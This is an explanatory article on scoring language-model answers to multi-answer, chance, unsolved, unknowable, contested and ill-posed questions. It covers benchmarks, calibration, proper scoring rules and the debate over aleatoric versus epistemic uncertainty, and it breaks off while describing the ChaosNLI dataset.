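# Evaluating AI answers to questions that have no single known answer

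## What kinds of question have no single known answer, and how are answers normally scored?

A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions by generating text piece by piece. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the responses. Most benchmarks use an *answer key*, which stores an answer to each question, and a response counts as right when it matches the stored answer. This works for "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", because only one name is right and anyone can look it up. It works badly, or not at all, when a question has several right answers, when the outcome still lies in the future, or when nobody has found the answer. Much of the mathematics for scoring such cases comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists had to grade statements like "70%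 chance of rain" long before language models existed.

### Six kinds of question

A *multi-answer question* has several correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. A model that answers camel, scorpion or fennec fox is correct.

A *chance question* asks about an outcome that present information can't determine. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example. No amount of training data lets a model predict it with certainty, though a good forecaster can say which temperatures are likely.

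An *unsolved question* has an answer that nobody has yet established. Until November 2026, the best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis was always either true or false, but mathematicians had no proof either way.

An *unknowable question* is one that no obtainable evidence would settle. For example, a test prompt in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) asks for the main topic of conversation at the first private dinner between Aristotle and Alexander the Great. If the dinner took place, it had a main topic, but no record of it survives. Some benchmark makers use the word more loosely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a question about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April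 2026 as unknowable. Any passer-by could have noted the colour, so the answer is hard to look up but not unknowable in the strict sense. The stronger models in the test chose the right answer from four options far more than a quarter of the time, so such questions leave room for an informed guess.

A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree because they differ in their values, their interpretations or how they weigh the evidence. A light example, also from *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, is "Who is the best musician of all time?" Two listeners who know the same recordings can disagree because one values technique and the other values influence.

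An *ill-posed question* rests on a false premise, lacks needed information or makes no sense. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. False premises are harder to spot. When Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, a probably fictional author, it named a book that does not exist.

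These kinds overlap. Kirichenko and colleagues use six groups of their own for questions that a model should hold back from answering, and describe the groups as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The question about the best musician is contested, and also ill-posed because it names no standard of "best". If the questioner defines "best" as most records sold, it becomes a question of fact.

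Questions can also change from one kind to another. Tomorrow's temperature is a matter of chance today but will be on record by the end of the week. The dog's dose becomes simple arithmetic once the owner supplies a weight. The Riemann hypothesis was unsolved until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. A benchmark with "nobody knows" as its stored answer was wrong by then, so the label "unsolved" needs a date. Even "unknowable" is a judgement about what evidence exists, which could change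 if, for example, a lost letter turned up.

### How a benchmark marks an answer

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is an especially careful example of the usual procedure. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) required every question to have a single, indisputable answer. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right; they had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered each question without seeing the stored answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched.

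A separate language model, the grader, marks responses automatically. It receives the question, the stored answer and the response, and returns one of three grades. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst is graded correct, one that also names Virgil van Dijk is graded incorrect even if it hedges about van Dijk, and "I don't know" is graded not attempted.

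*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Wei and colleagues also compute the share correct among attempted questions, and the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two shares. The two shares can rank models differently. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, while Claude left 35% unanswered. On attempted questions, Claude scored 44.5% and GPT-4o scored 38.0%.

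Designers of such tests try to screen out the six kinds of question above, but some get through. After a third person had answered 1,000 of the finished questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty, mostly because of ambiguous wording, contradictory sources or more than one right answer. One question about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two correct years, because the Pacific National Exhibition displayed the car in both 2014 and 2015. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later removed questions on which sources conflicted and, for numerical questions, replaced the single stored number with a range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. The ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%, so nearly two points of the model's earlier shortfall came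 from the answer key.

### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

Accuracy does not measure a model's confidence. To account for confidence, researchers need to express it as a number, which they commonly do in one of three ways.

The most direct way uses *token probabilities*. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The product of these probabilities along an answer is the probability of that exact wording. For example, if the model gives "Wout" a probability of 0.60 and then "Weghorst" 0.95, the name has probability 0.57. Longer answers tend to have smaller products simply because they contain more tokens, so Shorinwa and colleagues describe a correction that takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. One answer can also have many wordings, each with its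 own share of the probability. Companies that sell access to their models often do not disclose the probabilities.

*Stated confidence* needs no such access. The SimpleQA prompt asks for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions, gets its confidence figures the same way. The figures tend to be too high. Shorinwa and colleagues report that they fall mainly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that a stated figure may partly reflect the wording of the prompt and the model's habit of following instructions.

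*Agreement among repeated samples* measures a model's confidence by how often it gives the same answer. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times, with the usual random variation in its output switched on, and took the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. If 70 of the 100 responses are "Weghorst", the confidence is 0.70. For o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, this frequency roughly matched the accuracy, while the confidence percentages that the tested models stated were consistently too high. The method requires many runs per question and a way to decide when two responses are the same answer. Wei and colleagues compared the strings of characters, while other researchers use a second model to judge whether two responses mean the same thing.

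The three methods can give different numbers for the same model and question. Shorinwa and colleagues cite studies that disagree on whether stated percentages or token probabilities are more trustworthy, so a confidence figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the rate at which answers turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

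$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With a finite number of questions nobody can check every level separately, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

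Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chooses. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a variant based on the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight.

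Calibration and accuracy are separate properties, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error.

### Scoring rules, entropy and KL divergence

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast one outcome at a time. The forecaster states a distribution $P$ over the possible answers, an answer $y$ occurs, and the rule assigns a penalty $S(P, y)$. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability $p$, and $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

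$$S_{\text{Brier}} = (p - y)^2$$

With more than two answers, one adds up the squared errors over all of them, as in *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014). For two answers that sum is exactly twice the figure from the formula above, and published Brier scores follow both conventions. The *log score* looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that occurred:

$$S_{\log} = -\ln p(y)$$

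Both are *proper scoring rules*. If the forecaster believes that outcomes follow a distribution $Q$, the expected penalty $S(P,Q)$ is smallest when the forecaster reports $Q$ itself. In the notation of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, this is

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

A scoring rule is *strictly* proper if only the honest report minimises the expected penalty, as with the Brier and log scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define scores as rewards to maximise instead of penalties to minimise, but under either convention a forecaster cannot expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs.

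Benchmarks with an answer key usually apply the Brier score to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, with $y = 1$ if the answer matches the key. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this for 15 models on 200 four-option questions. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. They also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because its Brier score and that of the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The Brier score also doesn't measure calibration alone, because it depends on how often the answers are right. Random guessing with 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated but still has an expected score of 0.1875.

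Each proper scoring rule comes with a measure of spread and a measure of distance. For the log score the measure of spread is the *entropy* of the true distribution,

$$H(Q) = -\sum_y q(y) \ln q(y)$$

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler),

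$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the amount added to a forecaster's expected log score by reporting $P$ when $Q$ is true. The expected log score is therefore the entropy of $Q$ plus the KL divergence, and it can't be lower than the entropy.

### A two-answer example

An urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and someone will draw one ball at random. What colour will it be? The reference distribution is 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue, and its entropy is

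$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611 \text{ nats}$$

A forecaster who reports 0.9 for red has an expected log score of −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) = 0.765. This exceeds the entropy by 0.154, which is the KL divergence. The expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the honest report. The table gives the same quantities for four possible reports. It also gives the ECE over a long series of draws with replacement in which the forecaster always answers "red".

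| Reported probability of red | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | infinite | 0.3 |

Accuracy is 70% in every row. The Brier score and the ECE are equally bad for 0.5 and 0.9, while the log score is clearly worse for 0.9 and has no upper limit when a forecaster rules out something that then happens. The absolute error $|p - y|$, the counterexample in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), is not a proper rule and would favor a false report here. Its expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for the false report of 1.0.

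These results hold only on average. When a single draw comes up red, the report of 0.9 gets a log score of 0.105 and the honest report gets 0.357, so the overconfident forecaster looks better on 70% of draws. Even a forecaster who has counted the balls cannot get the expected score below 0.611 nats. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric, and they use the term epistemic for uncertainty that comes from not having seen inside the urn.

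### What an ideal answer looks like

A probability is the right response to the urn question, but it would be an odd response to the dog owner. Goloburda and colleagues make a similar point about uncertainty in general: a model that lacks knowledge should look the answer up or decline to answer, a model with several valid answers can present them, and a model facing an ambiguous question should ask what the user means. The three fairly small models in their experiments seldom asked. They overwhelmingly settled on one reading and answered it with apparent confidence. The ideal answer to each of the six kinds of question takes the following form.

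| Kind of question | Example | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-answer | Which animals live in the desert? | A list of correct answers, or any one of them if the question asks for one |
| Chance | What will the temperature be tomorrow? | A probability for each possible outcome |
| Unsolved | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? (before November 2026) | A proof or other solution that others can check; failing that, a statement that the problem is open |
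| Unknowable | What did Aristotle and Alexander discuss at their first private dinner? | A statement that the answer cannot be known, with the reason |
| Contested | Who is the best musician of all time? | A fair account of the main positions and the grounds for each |
| Ill-posed | How much prednisone should a dog of unstated weight get? | A correction of the question, or a request for the missing information |

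## Which uncertainty about an answer can more knowledge remove?

Counting the balls in the urn removes a forecaster's epistemic uncertainty but not their aleatoric uncertainty. "Epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge, and "aleatoric" from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice.

Whether more knowledge could remove a model's uncertainty matters most when the model can decline to answer, wait or look something up. If it must answer at once, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

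### Origins and definitions

Engineers used this distinction well before language models existed. The National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes the approach of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which wrote guidance on estimating earthquake hazards. The committee wanted analysts to quantify the two kinds of uncertainty separately and to show users the epistemic part in full.

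In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The label depends on the modeller, so two competent engineers can label the same uncertainty differently without disagreeing about the world. The two kinds also occur together. *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. Engineers treat the wind as random, but they estimate its statistics from a limited historical record. A longer record improves the estimate but doesn't make the wind less random.

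Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two questions to explain the difference between uncertainty that more knowledge can remove and uncertainty that it can't: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary settles the Swahili question (the word means head), but no reference book helps with the coin.

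A probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that is certainly fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally plausible. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is one half for both coins. After ten heads in a row, it is still one half for the fair coin but has risen to 11/12 for the unknown coin.

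Even the coin toss is aleatoric only from a certain point of view. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty, but it increases epistemic uncertainty because the new classification problem is harder to learn and needs more data. Citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they conclude that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" make sense only relative to a setting: the available inputs, the possible outputs, the models under consideration and the process that produces the data.

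*It's all in your head* (2026) takes the more radical view that every probability expresses a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance. This view is compatible with the distinction because the paper still separates the sources of uncertainty.

The word "statistical" also causes confusion. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give it as another name for aleatoric, but physicists use it for uncertainty that shrinks as the sample grows. Aleatoric uncertainty by definition does not shrink this way, so *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against treating the two words as synonyms.

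### The cross-entropy decomposition

For a question with a known answer distribution, the two kinds can be separated exactly. Let $q(y)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability that the model reports. The model's expected log score is the *cross-entropy*, $-\sum_y q(y) \ln p(y)$. For each answer,

$$-\ln p(y) = -\ln q(y) + \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Multiplying by $q(y)$ and adding up over all answers gives

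$$\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y) \ln p(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y) \ln q(y)}_{\text{entropy of the truth}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

In the earlier example, where the urn is 70/30 and the model reports 90/10, the model's expected logarithmic penalty of 0.765 nats is the sum of 0.611 and 0.154. Learning the true proportions would remove only the 0.154. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, credit Kull and Flach (2015) with reading the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. The same split exists for every strictly proper scoring rule. With the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, the model's expected penalty of 0.25 is the sum of an unavoidable 0.21 and an avoidable 0.04.

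The 0.611 nats are irreducible only for someone who knows only the contents of the urn. Suppose the balls lie in two layers of 50, with 45 red balls in the top layer and 25 in the bottom one, and each ball is equally likely to be drawn. A forecaster who learns which layer the ball comes from will report a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 for red. Their expected log score is 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.509. Knowing the layer removes 0.102 nats of uncertainty that had looked aleatoric.

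### How the ensemble version differs

The cross-entropy formula requires the true distribution, which researchers rarely have. A popular substitute uses only the model's own predictions. It needs several versions of a model, called an *ensemble*, which researchers usually get by training the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting points. If member $m$ of $M$ members predicts $P_m$ and the average prediction is $\bar P$, then

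$$\underbrace{H(\bar P)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(P_m)}_{\text{"aleatoric"}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\text{KL}}(P_m \,\|\, \bar P)}_{\text{"epistemic"}}$$

The last term is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much the members disagree and is zero when they all make the same prediction. Alamri and colleagues trace the use of this formula for the two kinds of uncertainty to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis.

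The two decompositions can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows both for the 70/30 urn, using four ensembles of two members each. All values except the members' predictions are in nats.

| Members' probabilities of red | Total | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") | KL divergence of the average prediction from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
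| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.082 |

If two members make the same mistake, the ensemble formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, even though counting the balls would correct them both. If they report 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives a positive value because they disagree, even though their average, 0.7, is exactly right.

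Alamri and colleagues restore the missing comparison with reality as a separate term, which they call grounding. They measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from model to truth, so the value for a 90/10 report is 0.116 instead of 0.154. Calculating grounding also requires the true distribution, so defining it clarifies what the ensemble formula leaves out but does not provide the missing information.

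Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument as distinguishing four quantities: a model's uncertainty, the expected fall in that uncertainty with more data, the accuracy of the model's predictions, and the spread of the data. The ensemble formula does not refer to learning or new data, so calling its last term "reducible" adds an assumption.

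### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report in *Position* that roughly one preprint a day used "aleatoric" or "epistemic" in its title or abstract in 2024. They identify seven schools of thought on what the words mean and show that some contradict each other even in very simple cases.

In one such case, a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two models, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. In the urn example, the forecaster would know that the balls are either all red or all blue. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, as in the last row of the table. But it is close to its minimum if it means the number of models that are still plausible, because only two remain out of infinitely many. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by distance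 from the training data, so the result depends on how many similar examples the learner has seen.

The two main definitions also rank learners differently. Alamri and colleagues calculate that a learner who finds every proportion of red equally plausible has a mutual information of only about 0.19 nats, much less than the learner torn between all red and no red. Counting plausible models reverses the ranking. Both rankings have some basis, because the torn learner has ruled out almost every proportion but still can't say which colour will come up.

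The schools also disagree about *model bias*, the error that remains because a model is too simple. For example, a straight line can't fit data that follow a curve, however many data points one adds. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because more data won't remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a more flexible model would. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who calls the error aleatoric may never try a better model.

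Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often nearly interchangeable. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who compared the two across a wide range of methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both estimates put the inputs in exactly the same order. The two kinds of estimate were also about equally good at detecting inputs unlike the training data and at predicting disagreement among human annotators.

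These correlations do not prove that the two concepts are the same. Some inputs may be high in both kinds of uncertainty, or the estimators may be poor. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors could be responsible, but they cite Gruber and colleagues, who found that even for a simple linear model, where an exact formula exists, the two kinds interact and do not simply add up to the total.

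Conversation makes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even less clear. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The uncertainty seems aleatoric because the wording alone doesn't determine the date. But the chatbot could ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If it decides to ask nothing further, the remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric again, by an argument that Kirchhof and colleagues adapt from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. They also cite a finding that such ambiguities are common, occurring in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

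Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words but ask researchers to define them each time. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) shows how much their meanings can vary. It includes instructions for a language model to classify wrong answers as epistemic errors if the reasoning was confident and aleatoric errors if it was hedged. Under these instructions, the wrong answer "I'm only guessing, but *kichwa* may mean tail" would count as an aleatoric error, although it is a clear case of epistemic uncertainty by Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition.

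### A proof that the usual measure and the usual definition disagree

Kendall and Gal (2017) wrote that epistemic uncertainty is what "can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition is inconsistent with the mutual-information measure.

The proof uses two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit $J$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region 0, every observation is a fresh toss of a fair coin, independent of $J$. In region 1, every observation equals $J$. All the training data come from region 0, but the question is about region 1, so the data give no information about the answer.

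However many tosses the learner sees, the probability that $J$ is 1 stays at one half. The total uncertainty about the answer is therefore always $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew $J$ would have no uncertainty left, so the aleatoric term is zero and the mutual information between $J$ and the answer accounts for everything:

$$\underbrace{\ln 2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\ln 2}_{\text{epistemic}} \quad \text{for any amount of training data}$$

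This uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the measure but not at all by the definition, because more training data removes none of it. If all uncertainty must be either aleatoric or epistemic, then it is aleatoric by the definition, even though the aleatoric term is zero. Yet a single observation from region 1 would remove it completely.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty in two. *Sample-reducible* uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source. *Mechanism-reducible* uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source. With aleatoric uncertainty, this makes three kinds. For a model trained only on English text that contains no Swahili, the meaning of *kichwa* is mechanism-reducible. A dictionary entry would reduce the uncertainty, while another million English books would not.

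A noisier version of the example shows how much the source of the data matters. Suppose observations in region 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty of 0.693 nats then consists of 0.325 aleatoric and 0.368 mechanism-reducible. Data from region 0 still do not reduce the 0.368, but by Young's bound ten observations from region 1 reduce it to at most 0.006. If one training example in a million comes from region 1, this uncertainty eventually disappears, but another of Young's bounds implies that at least a quarter of the 0.368 remains after 780,000 examples. Such uncertainty is strictly speaking sample-reducible, but with a limited budget it hardly differs from mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

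New data can even increase epistemic uncertainty as it is usually measured. In another of Young's examples, $J$ and the answer are two independent fair bits, and a sensor reports only whether they differ. Before the sensor reading, knowing $J$ would not help predict the answer, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. After the reading, the learner is just as unsure of the answer, but knowing $J$ would reveal it, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

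One objection is that most researchers don't take the definition so literally and would say only that some data or other could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young anticipates this and replies that common practice does rely on the literal version. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source, and some researchers validate an estimate by checking that it falls as the training set grows. Still, Hüllermeier and Waegeman define epistemic uncertainty by "additional information" in general, and the proof does not refute that broader definition.

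Young also proves that when training has a single best solution, all members of an ensemble end up making the same cautious prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero whatever the true epistemic uncertainty is. Young tested this on the noisy two-region problem with ensembles of eight small neural networks. The true value was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Young's second proof shows that when many solutions fit the data equally well, disagreement depends on how widely the random starting values varied. In a linear model, doubling the spread of the starting values quadruples the variance between members, even though knowledge about the problem hasn't changed.

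These experiments use small artificial problems, and Young notes that ensembles in practice fall between the two extremes. An ensemble can also recover the correct uncertainty if its starting values and training follow a suitable procedure. The theorems show that disagreement is not a reliable measure in general, but they do not show how large the error is for a language model.

### Reducible by which resource?

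Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty. According to Alamri and colleagues' summary, they argue that the alleged failures are flaws in particular mathematical formulations of the distinction. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the setting allows to change, such as the amount of data, the available measurements or the range of models. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another without contradiction.

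Alamri and colleagues agree that the words have a clear meaning once researchers state which resource may change. They consider three resources from the theory of machine learning: more data, a more flexible model, and more computation to find the best version of that model. To test the idea, they trained neural networks on an artificial problem in which they knew the true probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two units per layer were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. The excess looked like noise in the data because more data would not have helped, but it disappeared when they made the networks wider.

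They also found that a model can become more uncertain as it improves. A flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more examples raised its uncertainty while bringing its predictions closer to the truth. The same happens when a forecaster who reported 90/10 for the urn counts the balls and switches to 70/30. The entropy of the forecast rises from 0.325 to 0.611 nats, while the expected log score improves from 0.765 to 0.611.

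This defence is close to Young's position, because both make reducibility depend on what one is allowed to collect or change. They differ mainly on whether two words are enough. The defence works, but readers can no longer tell from the word "epistemic" alone what would reduce the uncertainty. If any resource is allowed, including complete knowledge of the physical world, even uncertainty about a coin toss is epistemic.

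### Applying the distinction to the six kinds of question

Chance questions fit best. Better measurements and better models improve the forecast of tomorrow's temperature, up to a point. The rest is aleatoric.

Unsolved questions have a single true answer, so the entropy of the true distribution is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. Before November 2026, a mathematician who gave the Riemann hypothesis a probability of one half had an expected log score of 0.693 nats, all of it KL divergence. The axioms of mathematics already implied the answer, so mathematicians lacked the reasoning that led to it rather than data in the usual sense.

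The two definitions give opposite results for unknowable questions. Uncertainty about what Aristotle and Alexander discussed at dinner is epistemic if defined by its source, because it comes purely from missing knowledge, but not if defined by reducibility, because no obtainable evidence would settle the question. It also falls outside Young's mechanism-reducible category, which requires a source of data that somebody could consult.

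When a question has many correct answers, a wide spread of answers may involve no ignorance. A zoologist who knows every desert animal still can't predict whether the next person asked to name one will say "camel" or "scorpion". Researchers usually call such variation aleatoric, although all these answers are correct. The spread reflects ignorance only when it includes wrong answers, such as "penguin". Someone who saw the benchmark's answer key could predict the stored answer perfectly without learning anything about deserts.

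Ill-posed questions don't fit well into either category. The dog owner's question omits the dog's weight, and at 5 mg per kilogram a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg. The owner can remove this uncertainty by stating the weight, but more veterinary training data can't. Questions with a false premise fit even less well. If Jamie Feldman never wrote a cookbook, there is no true distribution over the titles of Feldman's cookbooks, and neither entropy nor KL divergence is defined. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) offers a third category for such cases, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an analysis uses adequate variables and categories.

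Contested questions are the hardest to fit into the distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. One can replace "Who is the best musician of all time?" with "Whom would a randomly chosen listener name?", which has a true distribution of answers. A larger survey reduces the epistemic uncertainty about that distribution, while the variation between listeners remains. But the survey cannot settle whether technique should count for more than influence, and disagreement about that comes from neither ignorance nor chance. Many contested questions also contain a factual part that more knowledge could settle. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on how a ban would affect air quality and shop revenues, which researchers can study. Two residents who accept every finding may still disagree about how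 much revenue cleaner air is worth.

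## Why do standard accuracy and calibration scores fail without one right answer?

A survey can show how people divide over a question, but most benchmarks discard that information. Their makers ask several people to label each item and store only the most common label, the *majority label*, as the right answer.

Suppose a benchmark has many items with two options, and on every item 70% of people choose A. One model always reports 70% for A, which matches how people divide. Another always reports 99%. If the majority label counts as correct, both models have an accuracy of 100%. The first model's confidence is 0.30 below its accuracy, so its ECE is 0.30, while the overconfident model's ECE is only 0.01.

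The result reverses if the benchmark marks each answer against the label of one randomly chosen person. A is then right 70% of the time, and the ECEs are 0 and 0.29. The table also gives the expected Brier and log scores.

| Score | 70% model, majority label | 99% model, majority label | 70% model, random person's label | 99% model, random person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
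| ECE | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.294 |
| Log score (nats) | 0.357 | 0.010 | 0.611 | 1.389 |

Both models get the same accuracy under either marking scheme. The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities for the event being scored. With majority labels, that event is "most people choose A", which is certain, so both scores favour the 99% model. The 70% model is therefore underconfident if its task is to predict the majority's choice, but scoring against majority labels doesn't measure how well a model represents disagreement.

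### The oracle test on ChaosNLI

Baan, Aziz and colleagues made this argument in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) and tested it on ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal published in 2020. For most of its items, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second is definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie and colleagues picked 4,645 items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new votes for each. For the pair "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 annotators chose correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

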